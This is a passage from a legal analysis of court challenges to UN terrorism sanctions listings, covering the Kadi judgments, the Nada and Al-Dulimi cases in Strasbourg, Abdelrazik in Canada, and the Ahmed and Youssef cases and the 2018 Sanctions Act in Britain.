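The Commission had no secret evidence to offer in Kadi's case, but the judges set rules for authorities that do. Those rules, in paragraphs 125 to 129, draw on *ZZ*, a June 2013 ruling about a French-Algerian dual national whom Britain had refused to readmit on security grounds.

An authority cannot withhold evidence from the court on the ground that it is secret. It gives the judges the evidence and its reasons for keeping it from the listed person, and they decide whether those reasons are good. If they think the person could safely see some or all of the evidence, the authority may disclose it to that extent. If it refuses, the judges ignore the evidence it should have disclosed and decide the case on the rest.

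If the need for secrecy is genuine, the judges may take the evidence into account, but they must try to compensate the person for the disadvantage. They can have the authority give him a summary of it. They must also consider whether his inability to respond makes the evidence less convincing. Suppose an informant reports that a trader met a bomb-maker in Istanbul on a certain day. The trader might have been in hospital that day, but he cannot prove it if he never learns the date. The judges should therefore give the report less weight than they would if he had seen it and had no answer.

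This is fairer than the General Court's refusal in 2005 to look at the evidence, but judges must still estimate the strength of a reply they have not heard. The judgment also does not provide for a security-cleared lawyer to argue against the secret material on the person's behalf, as British courts allow.

When the Court of Justice wrote these rules, the General Court had no procedure for applying them. It created one in Article 105 of its new rules of procedure, adopted in 2015, and added the security arrangements in 2016. An authority can withdraw secret material it has submitted if it disagrees with the judges' decision on disclosure. For years afterwards, sanctions lawyers reported that no institution had used the procedure.

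### Kadi before an American court

The United States had much more of the evidence than the EU courts in Luxembourg did. Kadi challenged his American listing in Washington, and in March 2012 Judge John Bates upheld it in *Kadi v. Geithner*. Under American administrative law, a court sets aside such a decision only if it is arbitrary or lacks support in the agency's file, and judges are especially deferential on national security. The law also allowed the Treasury to show the judge classified material without showing it to Kadi.

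Within sixteen months, an American court and a European court reached opposite results about the same man and many of the same accusations. The different standards of review may partly explain this. Bates had to ask whether the Treasury could reasonably have reached its conclusion, while the Court of Justice had to determine whether an allegation was substantiated. But the files also differed. The Treasury's 2004 memorandum contained accusations missing from the UN summary, including money transfers to Julaidan and Ayadi and payments to organisations in the Balkans as late as 2001. Kadi denied supporting terrorism, but in the American case both he and Bates had a detailed file to examine.

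The courts in Luxembourg might have upheld a listing based on a file like the Treasury's, since a single well-documented payment could have been enough. The Commission would also probably have had difficulty defending its listing before Judge Bates, because even a deferential American court expects an agency to point to some evidence in its own records. The American case is therefore a poor test of how far the standard of review decides the result.

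Comparing Advocate General Bot's opinion with the judgment shows that the standard of review decided the case. Bot and the thirteen judges had the same summary of reasons, the same comments from Kadi and the same reply from the Commission. Bot asked whether Kadi had exposed a manifest error and would have upheld the freeze, while the judges asked whether the Commission had substantiated its reasons and ruled against it. Neither side could prove its point, so the standard determined who lost.

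The American government had defended its own listing of Kadi in court, but it let the Committee remove him from the UN list seven months after Bates ruled. It could have referred the delisting to the Security Council and vetoed it there. The Treasury took him off the American list in November 2014.

### Will intelligence services share their evidence?

Bot's most practical objection was that governments had agreed only with difficulty to give the Committee confidential information, and might stop if the Committee had to pass it to Brussels. The UN's decisions would then become worse and less fair. An intelligence service that receives a tip from a foreign partner often cannot share it without the partner's consent, and it may fear for a source's life.

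The judgment does not force any government to share evidence. If the Commission asks for it and the Committee refuses, the reason for the listing may fail in court. This answers only part of the objection, because some listed people will be dangerous and will still win in Luxembourg when the only proof against them is in a file its owner will not disclose. The Court accepted that result because the alternative was to uphold accusations that no judge had tested and that, in Kadi's case, the Commission had not tested either.

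There is little sign of the wider harm that Bot feared. Governments kept making arrangements to show the Ombudsperson classified information. This is only indirect evidence, because she does not pass secrets to European judges, and nobody outside the intelligence services can know what they have withheld. For sanctions it decides on its own, the EU Council has relied heavily on press articles, company records and other public sources. These can establish who owns a Russian steel company but are much less likely to reveal who financed a bombing.

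The 2013 test now applies to those sanctions as well as the ones the Union takes over from the UN. Judges applied it in 2021 when they upheld Aisha Qadhafi's challenge to the Union's restrictions. The EU Council had relied on public statements she made in 2011 and 2013, and the judges held that these no longer justified keeping her on the list. As with Ayadi's appointment, the facts were too old. Unlike Kadi, however, she was still on the UN list, so the European institutions faced both a judgment in her favour and a UN measure against her.

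In April 2024 the General Court annulled the first listings of two Russian businessmen, Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman. The EU Council had accused them of supporting those responsible for the war in Ukraine. The judges accepted that the evidence might show some closeness to President Putin or his circle, but found it did not show that the two men had supported actions against Ukraine. Their assets stayed frozen, because the annulled decisions covered only the period to March 2023 and the EU Council had since renewed the listings. In June 2023 the EU Council had also widened its criteria to cover leading businesspeople operating in Russia, whatever their relations with the government. That is much easier to prove from public sources, and under the 2013 test the court then checks only whether the EU Council has proved it.

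## Nada and Al-Dulimi: the European Court of Human Rights and UN sanctions

The *Kadi* judgments protect people only against measures of the European Union. Switzerland is not a member, and in 2006 its government ordered the confiscation of about 270 million Swiss francs from an Iraqi on a UN list and the company he managed, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016). That court sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints against the states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, now 46 of them. It decides whether a state has breached the Convention and may award compensation, but it cannot annul a law or a sanctions list. A committee of governments then checks that the state remedies the breach. A government accused over UN sanctions will naturally answer that it only did what the Security Council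 ordered. The court changed its response to that defence several times between 2007 and 2016.

### From Kosovo to Basra

In March 2000, boys playing near Mitrovica, in Kosovo, found cluster bombs from NATO's 1999 air campaign. One exploded, killing Gadaf Behrami and blinding his brother. Their father blamed France, whose soldiers were responsible for the area as part of the NATO-led force in Kosovo. Another man, Ruzhdi Saramati, complained that commanders of the force had detained him for months without trial.

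In May 2007 the court declined to examine either complaint. The Council had authorised the force under Chapter VII and, in the judges' view, had kept "ultimate authority and control" over it, so the soldiers' acts were the UN's. The court could not review those acts because the UN has not joined the Convention. This was a broad view of control, since NATO ran the force from day to day. Applying it to sanctions would have let governments pass every complaint on to the UN. France asked the court to do so in Al-Dulimi's case, and the judges unanimously refused. They held that a state is responsible for what its own officials do, even if an international obligation required it.

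By then the court had moved away from *Behrami*. British soldiers had arrested Hilal Al-Jedda, an Iraqi and British national, in Baghdad in October 2004 and held him in Basra for more than three years without charge. Britain argued that resolution 1546, which authorised the international force in Iraq, obliged it to intern him, and that under Article 103 of the UN Charter this obligation prevailed over the Convention's right to liberty. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted the argument.

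In July 2011 the Strasbourg judges rejected, by sixteen votes to one, Britain's argument that its obligations under the UN Charter overrode the Convention. They held Britain responsible for its soldiers' conduct. Because the Charter ties the Council to the UN's purposes, which include human rights, they said a court must presume that the Council does not intend to oblige states to breach fundamental principles of human rights. If a resolution is ambiguous, the court must choose the reading that fits the Convention best. The judges expected the Council to use "clear and explicit language" if it wanted states to depart from human rights law. Resolution 1546 allowed the multinational force in Iraq to take all necessary measures, and an annexed letter from the American Secretary of State mentioned internment. The judges concluded that the resolution permitted internment but did not require it,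 so Britain had no obligation to hold Al-Jedda that could prevail over the Convention under Article 103.

The main criticism of the 2008 *Kadi* judgment was that the Court of Justice had relied only on European principles. The presumption avoids this criticism because it comes from the UN Charter, so courts anywhere can use it. Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, the Portuguese judge in Al-Dulimi's case, nevertheless thought it had little value. He argued that if a resolution imposes no obligation, there is no conflict to avoid, and if it clearly imposes one, the presumption is overridden. He was right about those two situations, but a resolution can also impose an obligation without making its extent clear, and the presumption can then decide the case.

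### Confined to 1.6 square kilometres

Youssef Nada, a businessman with Egyptian and Italian nationality, had lived since 1970 in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres inside the Swiss canton of Ticino. Lake Lugano separates the enclave from the rest of Italy. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Harmonisation of divergent international law obligations* notes that nobody can enter or leave without passing through Switzerland.

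The 1267 Committee listed Nada in November 2001, on the same day as the Al Barakaat network. In January 2002 the Council adopted resolution 1390, which ordered all states to stop listed people from entering or crossing their territory. From late 2003 the Swiss authorities enforced this against Nada, who was then 72. The ban did not oblige a state to turn away its own nationals, so Italy was free to admit him, but he could not get there. Swiss prosecutors found nothing to support the accusations against him and closed their investigation in May 2005. Switzerland's highest court, the Federal Court, still dismissed his appeal in November 2007. It considered the UN's delisting procedure unsatisfactory but held that Switzerland could not remove him from the list by itself.

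The presumption from Al-Jedda's case could not help Nada, because resolution 1390 expressly required states to keep listed people out. In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), all seventeen judges of the European Court of Human Rights nonetheless found a breach of his right to respect for private and family life. The resolution exempted travel that was necessary for a judicial process, allowed the Committee to approve other journeys case by case, and urged states to enforce the measures through laws or administrative steps "where appropriate". The judges inferred that Switzerland had some latitude in carrying it out, "admittedly limited but nevertheless real". Switzerland therefore could not simply point to the resolution, but had to show that it had taken, or at least tried to take, all possible measures to adapt the sanctions to Nada's situation.

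Switzerland could not show this. It had closed its investigation without finding anything, but waited more than four years, until September 2009, to tell the Committee. The Committee delisted Nada later that month. The judges also gave weight to his age, his health and Campione's unusual location. The Swiss government objected that he had not used every procedure for getting travel exemptions. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *In Nada v. Switzerland, ECHR Finds Swiss Implementation of UN Counter-Terror Sanctions* (2012), the court considered this unimportant, because his complaint concerned the listing itself and he had tried to get off the list. It also found that he had no effective remedy, since no Swiss court had examined the merits of his complaint and nothing in the resolutions prevented one from doing so.

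Three of the judges agreed with the result but doubted the reasoning. Their *Joint Concurring Opinion of Judges Bratza, Nicolaou and Yudkivska* (2012) expressed "considerable doubts" that Switzerland had any real latitude. The judges were right to be sceptical about the border, because a Swiss guard who let Nada through without the Committee's approval would have breached the resolution. Their doubts are less persuasive about the letter Switzerland failed to send, because Switzerland could have told the Committee that the investigation was closed, or asked for a wider exemption, without breaching anything. The judgment is therefore strongest as a ruling that a state must try to help a listed person. It does not explain what Switzerland should have done if it had tried everything and the Committee had refused.

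### Sayadi and Vinck: responsibility for proposing a name

The UN Human Rights Committee had already required a state to make such efforts. This group of independent experts considers complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, though its findings do not legally bind states. In October 2008 it ruled on the case of Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, the couple for whom a Brussels court had ordered Belgium to seek delisting. The 1267 Committee had listed them in January 2003 based on information from Belgium, which had opened a criminal investigation only a few months earlier.

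The experts accepted that Belgium could not remove the couple from the list, but held it responsible for the presence of their names there and for the resulting travel ban. They found that Belgium had violated the couple's freedom of movement and right to privacy, and that it had to compensate them, publish its requests for their removal and do everything it could to have them delisted. The 1267 Committee delisted both in July 2009. The ruling may have helped, but Belgium had already asked for their removal twice, and the Committee was by then reviewing every name on its list.

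The experts were less demanding about access to a court. They found no violation because the couple had won an order in Brussels and Belgium had obeyed it, which the experts considered an effective remedy "within the limits of the jurisdiction of the State party". No judge, however, had examined whether the couple belonged on the list. The approach works well against a government that proposed the name, since it can explain to the Committee why the proposal was wrong, but a state that only receives the name from the Committee usually knows much less.

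### An Iraqi's money in Geneva

Switzerland had not proposed the listing of Khalaf Al-Dulimi, who lives in Jordan. According to the Security Council, he had been head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services, and he managed Montana Management, a Panamanian company with large deposits in Geneva. In May 2003, after Saddam Hussein's government fell, the Council adopted resolution 1483, which ordered states to freeze the assets of senior officials of the old government "without delay" and "immediately" transfer them to a Development Fund for Iraq. The committee for the Iraq list added Al-Dulimi and his company in April 2004. The consequences were more drastic than for Kadi because the measure was meant to take the money permanently.

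Switzerland suspended the confiscation at Al-Dulimi's request and supported his application to the Iraq committee. The committee's chair asked for documents, and Al-Dulimi replied that he wanted to give evidence in person. Nothing came of this, and in September 2005 he asked the Swiss to resume the confiscation procedure. They ordered the confiscation in November 2006, and he appealed to the Federal Court. Five days before it ruled, his lawyers pointed it to Advocate General Poiares Maduro's opinion in favour of Kadi. The Federal Court relied instead on the 2005 judgments against Kadi and Al Barakaat, which the Court of Justice overturned just over seven months later. It checked only that Al-Dulimi and the company were on the list and that the assets were theirs.

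Al-Dulimi could not turn to the Ombudsperson, whose mandate has never covered the Iraq list. He applied through the Focal Point, a UN office which at the time only forwarded delisting requests, and was refused in January 2009. Pinto de Albuquerque called the gap between the two procedures "abyssal". He also recalled that the Council can be badly wrong about facts, as when it blamed the Basque group ETA for the Madrid train bombings of March 2004.

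### Two routes to the same finding

A Chamber of seven judges ruled for Al-Dulimi in November 2013, by four votes to three. It found that resolution 1483 left Switzerland no discretion, so it could not follow the Grand Chamber's reasoning in *Nada*. It instead applied the equivalent protection test from *Bosphorus* to the UN, which failed because the Focal Point did not offer protection comparable to the Convention's. The Federal Court had not made up for this deficiency. The Chamber held that Switzerland had breached Article 6 of the Convention, which guarantees a fair hearing, because Al-Dulimi had for years been unable to challenge the confiscation.

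Earlier that year the Chamber had wanted to pass the case to the Grand Chamber of seventeen judges, but the Swiss government had objected. After losing in the Chamber, the government itself asked for the case to be referred to the Grand Chamber. In June 2016 the Grand Chamber also ruled against it, by fifteen votes to two, but for different reasons.

The Grand Chamber rejected Al-Dulimi's argument that access to a court is jus cogens, and accepted that it had no authority to rule on whether the Council's acts were lawful. Resolution 1483 plainly required confiscation, but Al-Dulimi complained that no judge would examine his listing. The Grand Chamber therefore asked whether the resolution prohibited such an examination, a narrower question than the Chamber's. It found no clear or explicit wording that did. Strengthening the presumption from Al-Jedda's case, it held that a resolution without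 such wording "must always be understood" as allowing national courts enough scrutiny to prevent arbitrary listings.

The European Court of Human Rights held that if a listed person makes a substantiated and tenable claim that the listing is arbitrary, the national court must be able to obtain sufficiently precise information about it, in confidence if necessary. If it cannot, this strongly indicates that the measure is arbitrary, especially when the obstacle lasts. The listed person must also have a genuine opportunity to submit evidence. Switzerland had breached Article 6 because its judges had checked only that the names were on the list and who owned the assets. Al-Dulimi had never explained precisely why he should not be on the list, but the Court did not hold this against him because the Swiss courts had not rejected his appeal for that reason.

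On this reading, Switzerland could have obeyed both the Council and the Convention. The Grand Chamber therefore found no conflict of obligations, so it did not need to decide which obligation prevailed under Article 103 or apply the equivalent protection test.

### Did the judges rewrite the resolution?

Several judges who voted for Al-Dulimi thought this reading artificial. Pinto de Albuquerque, joined by three colleagues, accused the majority of reinventing the text. He pointed out that the resolution ordered states to act "without delay" and "immediately", which is hard to reconcile with months or years of litigation. The resolution's only relevant exception covered assets subject to a "prior" court or administrative decision, which he took to mean one made before the resolution. The Council wanted a quick and uniform response to a country in ruins, and separate court procedures in each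 state would defeat that purpose.

The Swiss judge Helen Keller, who had also sat in the Chamber, added that nobody involved, including Switzerland, Britain, France and the UN bodies, had read the resolution as the majority did. She noted that the court normally leaves the EU's own institutions to interpret EU law, and thought it should show the same restraint towards UN law. She wrote that the majority's approach gave "zero, zilch, nada" in guidance to states without any discretion.

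Linos-Alexandre Sicilianos, the Greek judge, defended the majority. He argued that international law has a strong presumption against conflicts between obligations, and that a court should resort to Article 103 only after it has exhausted every reading that respects human rights. Such a reading lets a state honour both the Charter and the Convention. To support it, he interpreted the exception for prior decisions as covering any assets already in dispute. This is unconvincing, because it deprives the word "prior" of most of its meaning, and Al-Dulimi had no prior decision in his favour.

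Switzerland's conduct is better evidence for the majority. In the three and a half years between the resolution and the confiscation orders, the government paused the process for Al-Dulimi's application to the Iraq committee and let him comment on a draft of the decision. In 2009 it suspended the confiscation until the Strasbourg court had ruled. It also released about a million francs for his lawyers and court costs. If "immediately" allowed all this, it is difficult to see why it did not allow a judge to check whether he belonged on the list. Pinto de Albuquerque replied that Switzerland's actions cannot prove what the UN allowed, and that the majority had not checked whether the UN had authorised the payments. That is a fair objection to relying on the payments, but it does not show that the resolution forbade review.

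The more important disagreement concerns a resolution that expressly excludes the courts. Sicilianos thought that Article 103 would then decide the matter, so the Council's order would prevail unless it breached jus cogens. Pinto de Albuquerque and Keller would have applied the equivalent protection test even then, so a state could still be in breach of the Convention. Their approach better protects people when the Council is determined to exclude the courts. It also gives the UN a reason to strengthen its own procedures, for example by providing an Ombudsperson for every list, because Strasbourg might then defer to them. The majority left the question open. A sixth judge, Egidijus Kūris of Lithuania, also expressed reservations, so at most nine of the seventeen judges accepted the majority's reasoning in full.

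### What the listed person gets

| Person | Ruling | What it gave the person | What ended the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadi | The Court of Justice annulled his EU freeze in 2008 and upheld a second annulment in 2013 | Reasons and a right to reply, then a finding that the accusations were unproved | UN delisting, October 2012 |
| Sayadi and Vinck | The UN Human Rights Committee found a violation by Belgium in 2008 | A non-binding call for compensation and further efforts to delist them | UN delisting, July 2009 |
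| Nada | The Strasbourg court found a violation by Switzerland in 2012 | A public finding in his favour and his legal costs | UN delisting, September 2009 |
| Al-Dulimi | The Strasbourg court found a violation by Switzerland in 2016 | The prospect of a hearing before a Swiss court | Nothing by the time of the ruling |

None of these rulings released money or opened a border by itself. Annulment comes closest, because it removes the legal basis of the freeze, so the authorities must adopt a new measure to keep the money blocked. A finding based on interpretation leaves the national measure in force until the state changes it. The European Court of Human Rights awarded Al-Dulimi nothing, since Switzerland had not yet carried out the confiscation and any loss was hypothetical. His next step was to ask the Federal Court to reopen his case.

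A listed person would start from a weaker position in Strasbourg than Kadi had in Luxembourg. Under the 2013 *Kadi* test, the authority must prove at least one sufficient reason for the listing. In Strasbourg, as Sicilianos understood the judgment, the listed person must first show that the listing was arbitrary. Pinto de Albuquerque thought the two tests very close, because a court that receives no information will have a strong reason to find the listing arbitrary. The tests would probably lead to the same result for a person like Kadi, who can answer every accusation in detail. Someone who can offer only a bare denial may lose in Strasbourg before the government has to produce its evidence.

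Strasbourg's interpretive approach can be used more widely, however. Its judgments apply to countries outside the European Union, including Switzerland, Turkey and now Britain, and any court that accepts the UN Charter can adopt the presumption behind them. The approach also puts pressure on the Council, because to displace the presumption its members would have to vote openly for a sentence denying people access to a court. Luxembourg's protection does not depend on the Council's wording, since an explicit ban on judicial review in a resolution would not change the European treaties.

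Interpretation appeals to governments because it postpones a conflict with the Council, but it may not prevent one. Suppose the Federal Court had examined Al-Dulimi's listing and found it arbitrary. Keller proposed that the government should then ask the UN for more information, and that the court should set a deadline and unfreeze the money if no adequate answer came. That would be fair to Al-Dulimi, but Switzerland would be returning money that resolution 1483 ordered it to send to Iraq. The majority did not explain how Switzerland could do this while still obeying the Council.

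## Ahmed and Abdelrazik: national courts and the UN list

The European Court of Human Rights faulted Switzerland in 2016 because its judges had checked little more than whether Al-Dulimi's name was on a UN list. Years earlier, Canadian and British courts had ruled in favour of men on the 1267 list without deciding the limits of the Security Council's powers. The Canadian case, Abdelrazik, concerned a passport, and the British case, Ahmed, concerned the United Nations Act 1946.

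### A Canadian in the embassy in Khartoum

Abousfian Abdelrazik came to Canada from Sudan as a refugee in 1990 and became a citizen five years later. In Montreal he knew Ahmed Ressam, who plotted to blow up Los Angeles airport, and he testified for the prosecution at Ressam's trial. In March 2003 he went to Sudan to see his sick mother. The Sudanese authorities detained him twice without charge, for about twenty months in all. He says guards beat him with a rubber hose. Between the two detentions, Sudan's justice ministry cleared him in writing of any link to al-Qaida.

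According to the Federal Court of Canada's judgment in *Abousfian Abdelrazik v The Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2009), the US Treasury designated Abdelrazik as a supporter of al-Qaida on 20 July 2006, the day of his second release, and the 1267 Committee listed him eleven days later. Canada was not on the Council and had not proposed his listing. In 2007 the Canadian police and intelligence service told the foreign ministry that they had no current, substantial information against him, and the minister forwarded his request for delisting. The Committee refused it that December without giving reasons.

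From April 2008 Abdelrazik lived in the Canadian embassy in Khartoum because he feared a third arrest. His passport had expired while he was in prison, and officials had repeatedly promised him an emergency passport once he had a flight home. After he found a seat that August, they also required him to have a paid ticket, although they knew he was destitute and believed the sanctions forbade them to help him. He produced a paid ticket for 3 April 2009, but two hours before departure the foreign minister refused the passport in a one-sentence letter, under a power to refuse passports on national security grounds.

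The government told the court that the UN list, not Canada, was keeping Abdelrazik in Sudan, and that he should apply to the Committee. Justice Russel Zinn disagreed, ruling on 4 June 2009 that the government had breached Abdelrazik's right to enter Canada, which section 6 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees to every citizen. The minister had given no basis for his opinion and had ignored his own department's procedure, which would have let Abdelrazik respond. Zinn also found that Canada's intelligence service had been complicit in the first detention.

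Zinn's criticism of the 1267 procedure was severe. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Abdelrazik Set to Return to Canada as Government Retreats from Confrontation* (2009) describes its tone as one of "genuine outrage". Zinn found nothing in the procedure that provided for basic fairness. The state that proposes a name may sit on the committee that decides whether to remove it, so "the accuser is also the judge". A listed person must show that he does not meet the criteria without knowing why he was listed, which Zinn compared to proving that fairies and goblins do not exist. He noted that Russia had blocked the removal of a former Taliban minister who had changed sides and governed an Afghan province alongside American and NATO troops.

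Zinn's criticisms explain why he would not accept an application to the Committee as Abdelrazik's remedy, but they did not decide the case, because a Canadian judge cannot annul a UN listing. He wrote six months before the Council created the Ombudsperson. His complaint that the accuser is also the judge applies less to the 1267 list now that one member can no longer block a removal alone.

### Reading the travel ban, and using it

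The travel ban that had confined Nada lets states admit their own nationals. The Canadian government argued, however, that the "territory" closed to listed people includes airspace, so Abdelrazik's flight home would breach the ban in every country it crossed. Zinn answered that the main treaty on civil aviation defines territory as land and territorial waters and treats airspace as the space above it. He also noted that Canada had told the Committee in 2003 that it had implemented the whole ban, although its laws did not stop listed people from flying over the country.

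Zinn's best argument was that the government's reading made the exception for nationals almost useless, because a listed citizen could enter Canada only if he was already standing at the border. He found support in the Committee's guidance, under which states need not report a listed person's transit when they rely on that exception. From this he inferred that a citizen could even change planes on the way home.

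That inference goes further than the resolution's words, which protect only a state's right to admit "its own nationals". If Zinn was right about this, Switzerland could have let Youssef Nada, an Italian citizen, cross Ticino to reach the rest of Italy. The Swiss authorities did not think so, and the European Court of Human Rights did not suggest it. Zinn's reading of "territory" is safer because it was enough to allow a flight over other countries without changing the rules on crossing them by land.

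He ordered the government to issue the passport, bring Abdelrazik to Montreal within thirty days and send an official with him unless he declined the escort. He also ordered Abdelrazik to appear in court on 7 July. The summons let the judge see for himself that the government had obeyed. It also brought the journey within the travel ban's exception for travel "necessary for the fulfilment of a judicial process".

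Zinn held that the same exception allowed Canada to pay the fare. This is the weakest step in the judgment. The exception is in the clause on travel and mentions only entry and transit, while a separate clause forbids states from giving a listed person money. Canada could have asked the Committee to approve the fare as an extraordinary expense, but the Committee could have refused.

The government did not appeal, and Abdelrazik reached Canada on 27 June 2009. He was still on the UN list, so anyone in Canada who gave him money, including an employer, risked breaking Canadian sanctions regulations. The Committee delisted him in November 2011, after he petitioned the Ombudsperson. He also sued the Canadian government and Lawrence Cannon, the minister who had refused the passport, for C$27 million. The case went to trial in October 2024.

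### Orders that Parliament never voted on

In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court quoted Zinn's criticism in the first appeals it heard after replacing the House of Lords as Britain's highest court. Five men had challenged freezes on their assets. Three were brothers from east London, including Mohammed Jabar Ahmed, whom the Treasury suspected of helping terrorists but the police had never arrested. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010), two of the brothers had since disappeared, which their solicitor attributed to the strain the freeze had put on them and their families.

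The fourth man, Mohammed al-Ghabra, learned in December 2006 that the Treasury had frozen his assets. A few days later the Foreign Office wrote to him that the 1267 Committee had also listed him and that the listing bound every UN member. He discovered only afterwards that Britain had proposed the listing.

The fifth was Hani Youssef, an Egyptian who had lived in Britain since 1994. Another state had proposed him for the list. By 2009 the Foreign Secretary no longer thought Youssef belonged on it and asked the Committee to remove him, but several members would not agree. The Treasury maintained that the freeze must continue until they did. Until shortly before the hearing, Youssef's wife had to report to the Treasury every item the family bought, including what her children spent.

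The Treasury had frozen the men's assets under two Orders in Council, a form of legislation that ministers make. Ministers made both under section 1 of the United Nations Act 1946. When the Security Council calls on Britain to apply measures short of force, this section lets ministers make whatever provision appears "necessary or expedient" to apply them. Ministers must lay such an order before Parliament, but neither House votes on it.

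| | Terrorism Order 2006 | Al-Qaida and Taliban Order 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| UN basis | Resolution 1373, against terrorism generally | Resolution 1267 and its successors |
| Who chose the names | Mainly the Treasury | Mainly the 1267 Committee |
| What fell | The whole order | The article that froze the assets of everyone the Committee had listed |
| Why | It allowed freezes on reasonable suspicion, which the resolution did not require | It gave listed people no effective remedy in court |

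The judges were unanimous on the first order and split six to one on the second, according to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2010).

### How the court avoided the Council

The claimants did not dispute that the Council could order states to freeze individuals' assets, and Lord Mance thought that a British court could not rule on that question anyway. They could not rely much on the European Convention on Human Rights, because the House of Lords had ranked Council decisions above it in Al-Jedda's case. The European Court of Human Rights had not yet disagreed, and the Supreme Court considered itself bound to follow the Lords.

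This left the common law, the part of English law that judges have developed. Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, observed that Article 103 concerns obligations under treaties, not the rights people have under a country's own law. Those rights include the peaceful enjoyment of property and access to a court. Under the principle of legality, Parliament can take them away only by express words or necessary implication. The reason is democratic, since members of Parliament could vote away a basic right without noticing if general words were enough.

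Hope then turned to what Parliament had considered in 1946. The debates on the United Nations bill were about diplomatic and economic pressure on aggressive states, and no speaker mentioned coercive measures against a government's own citizens. He concluded that section 1 did not authorise ministers to override fundamental rights, even if doing so would help them carry out a resolution.

The Terrorism Order was the easier of the two to strike down. Resolution 1373 covers people who commit or attempt terrorist acts or help others to commit them. It does not mention suspicion, a lower threshold that the Treasury had added. Mance accepted that ministers might freeze a suspect's assets temporarily while they established the facts, but an indefinite freeze on suspicion alone applied the measure to a different and much larger group of people.

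That reasoning did not apply to the Al-Qaida Order, because the 1267 Committee had chosen the names and the order did what the Council required. Hope had written that a provision affecting basic rights could be "necessary" under the 1946 Act if there was no other way to carry out a resolution. An automatic freeze on everyone the Committee had listed would seem to meet that test. But he also held that some intrusions are so severe and indefinite that, without an effective means of challenge, they need express authorisation from Parliament. A British court could not help al-Ghabra by reviewing the Treasury's decision, because the Treasury had only applied the list.

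Lord Brown dissented on this order, which he thought faithfully implemented the resolutions. That is hard to deny. The 1946 Act existed so that Britain could carry out such decisions at once, and Article 25 of the UN Charter makes no exception for a government whose legislature has not yet voted. The majority's reply is stronger on principle than on the wording of the Act. British ministers sit on the Council and help write its resolutions. If the Act gave them unlimited power to implement those resolutions, they could agree to a measure in New York and then impose it at home without asking Parliament.

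### Fourteen days

The Treasury asked the judges to suspend the effect of their ruling for some weeks, as the UK Supreme Court's *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed al-Ghabra* (2010) records. The government feared that a bank that thought the orders void might release the money. Lord Hope had proposed a month's suspension for the Al-Qaida Order, so that the government could find another way to meet its UN obligations. The majority refused any suspension on 4 February. The court had held that the orders were beyond ministers' powers, and it would not lend itself to a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment".

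Parliament passed the Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act on 10 February, two weeks after the main judgment. The Act retroactively undid the victory of Ahmed and his brothers by treating the terrorism orders as valid from the start, and it kept the freezes in place until the end of the year. Their case did lead to better rules for people the Treasury might name, in a permanent Act passed in December 2010. That Act required the Treasury to have reasonable belief, not just suspicion, for any freeze longer than thirty days, and it allowed appeals to the High Court.

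The ruling changed even less for men on the UN list. The European regulation that carried out the 1267 sanctions applied directly in Britain, so the assets of al-Ghabra and Youssef stayed frozen under it. New British regulations set penalties for breaking it.

### What a minister answers for: Youssef's second case

Youssef next challenged Britain's part in his listing. Egypt had proposed him in 2005, and Britain blocked the proposal with a hold until the Foreign Secretary lifted it that September. In January 2016 the Supreme Court accepted that it could review the Foreign Secretary's decision, because he was a British official using British powers, but unanimously found that he had acted lawfully.

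Youssef suspected that Egypt's case rested on confessions its police had extracted by torture. His most serious argument was that the Foreign Secretary should not have let the proposal through without finding out. The judges held that the minister had to answer for the material he himself relied on, which had not been obtained by torture, but did not have to investigate what had persuaded the other members.

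This rule is practical because governments seldom tell one another how they obtained their intelligence, and a member that had to be certain about everyone else's evidence could hardly ever agree to a listing. But it means that no court examines the whole basis for a listing. Fifteen governments may each have a different reason for not objecting, and each could at most have to answer for its own reason in its own courts. Zinn had noticed a similar danger in Abdelrazik's case. The American announcement linked Abdelrazik to Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner whom American interrogators had waterboarded, and no Canadian official had to find out whether the accusation came from Abu Zubaydah.

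The judges also rejected Youssef's claim that the Foreign Secretary needed proof of the facts. Reasonable grounds for suspicion were enough for a UN listing, which is meant to be preventive. This does not contradict the *Ahmed* ruling, which concerned Treasury freezes under resolution 1373. The judges applied the ordinary standards of judicial review, asking whether the minister's decision was lawful and rational, rather than deciding for themselves whether Youssef belonged on the list, as he had wanted. Even if he had won, they could only have quashed Britain's consent, ten years after the Committee had acted on it. Britain might then have had to ask for his removal, as it had unsuccessfully done in 2009.

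### The Act of 2018

Until the end of 2020, a listed person in Britain could also sue in Luxembourg under the evidence test from the 2013 Kadi judgment. The General Court applied the test to al-Ghabra in December 2016 and upheld his listing. If he had won, he would have been free of the European freeze even while his name stayed on the UN list.

The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, which Parliament passed to replace European sanctions law after Brexit, does not give a court that power over UN names. Under section 13, regulations that carry out a UN freeze must cover everyone the UN has named. No minister decides whether a named person deserves the freeze, so there is no such decision to challenge. The argument that succeeded in 2010 no longer works, because Parliament has expressly authorised the automatic freeze.

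Under section 25, the listed person can ask the Foreign Secretary to use his best endeavours to have the name removed from the UN list. If he refuses, the person can apply under section 38 to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland. The court applies judicial review principles and can examine closed evidence, with a security-cleared lawyer arguing for the person. If the person wins, the Foreign Secretary must reconsider and may have to take the case to the Committee, but the freeze continues until the Committee agrees to remove the name. Sayadi and Vinck won much the same remedy in Brussels.

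People whom Britain names on its own initiative have a better remedy, because a court can set aside the British decision and end the freeze. However, the Act restored reasonable suspicion as a sufficient ground for naming them. In 2010 the Supreme Court had objected to ministers adopting this test without Parliament's clear authority, but it had not denied that Parliament could adopt it.

The Act gives a UN-listed person a weaker remedy than Kadi got from the European courts, but Britain could not release the money of someone still on the UN list without breaching Article 25. The weaker remedy matters most to people on the lists that the Ombudsperson does not cover.

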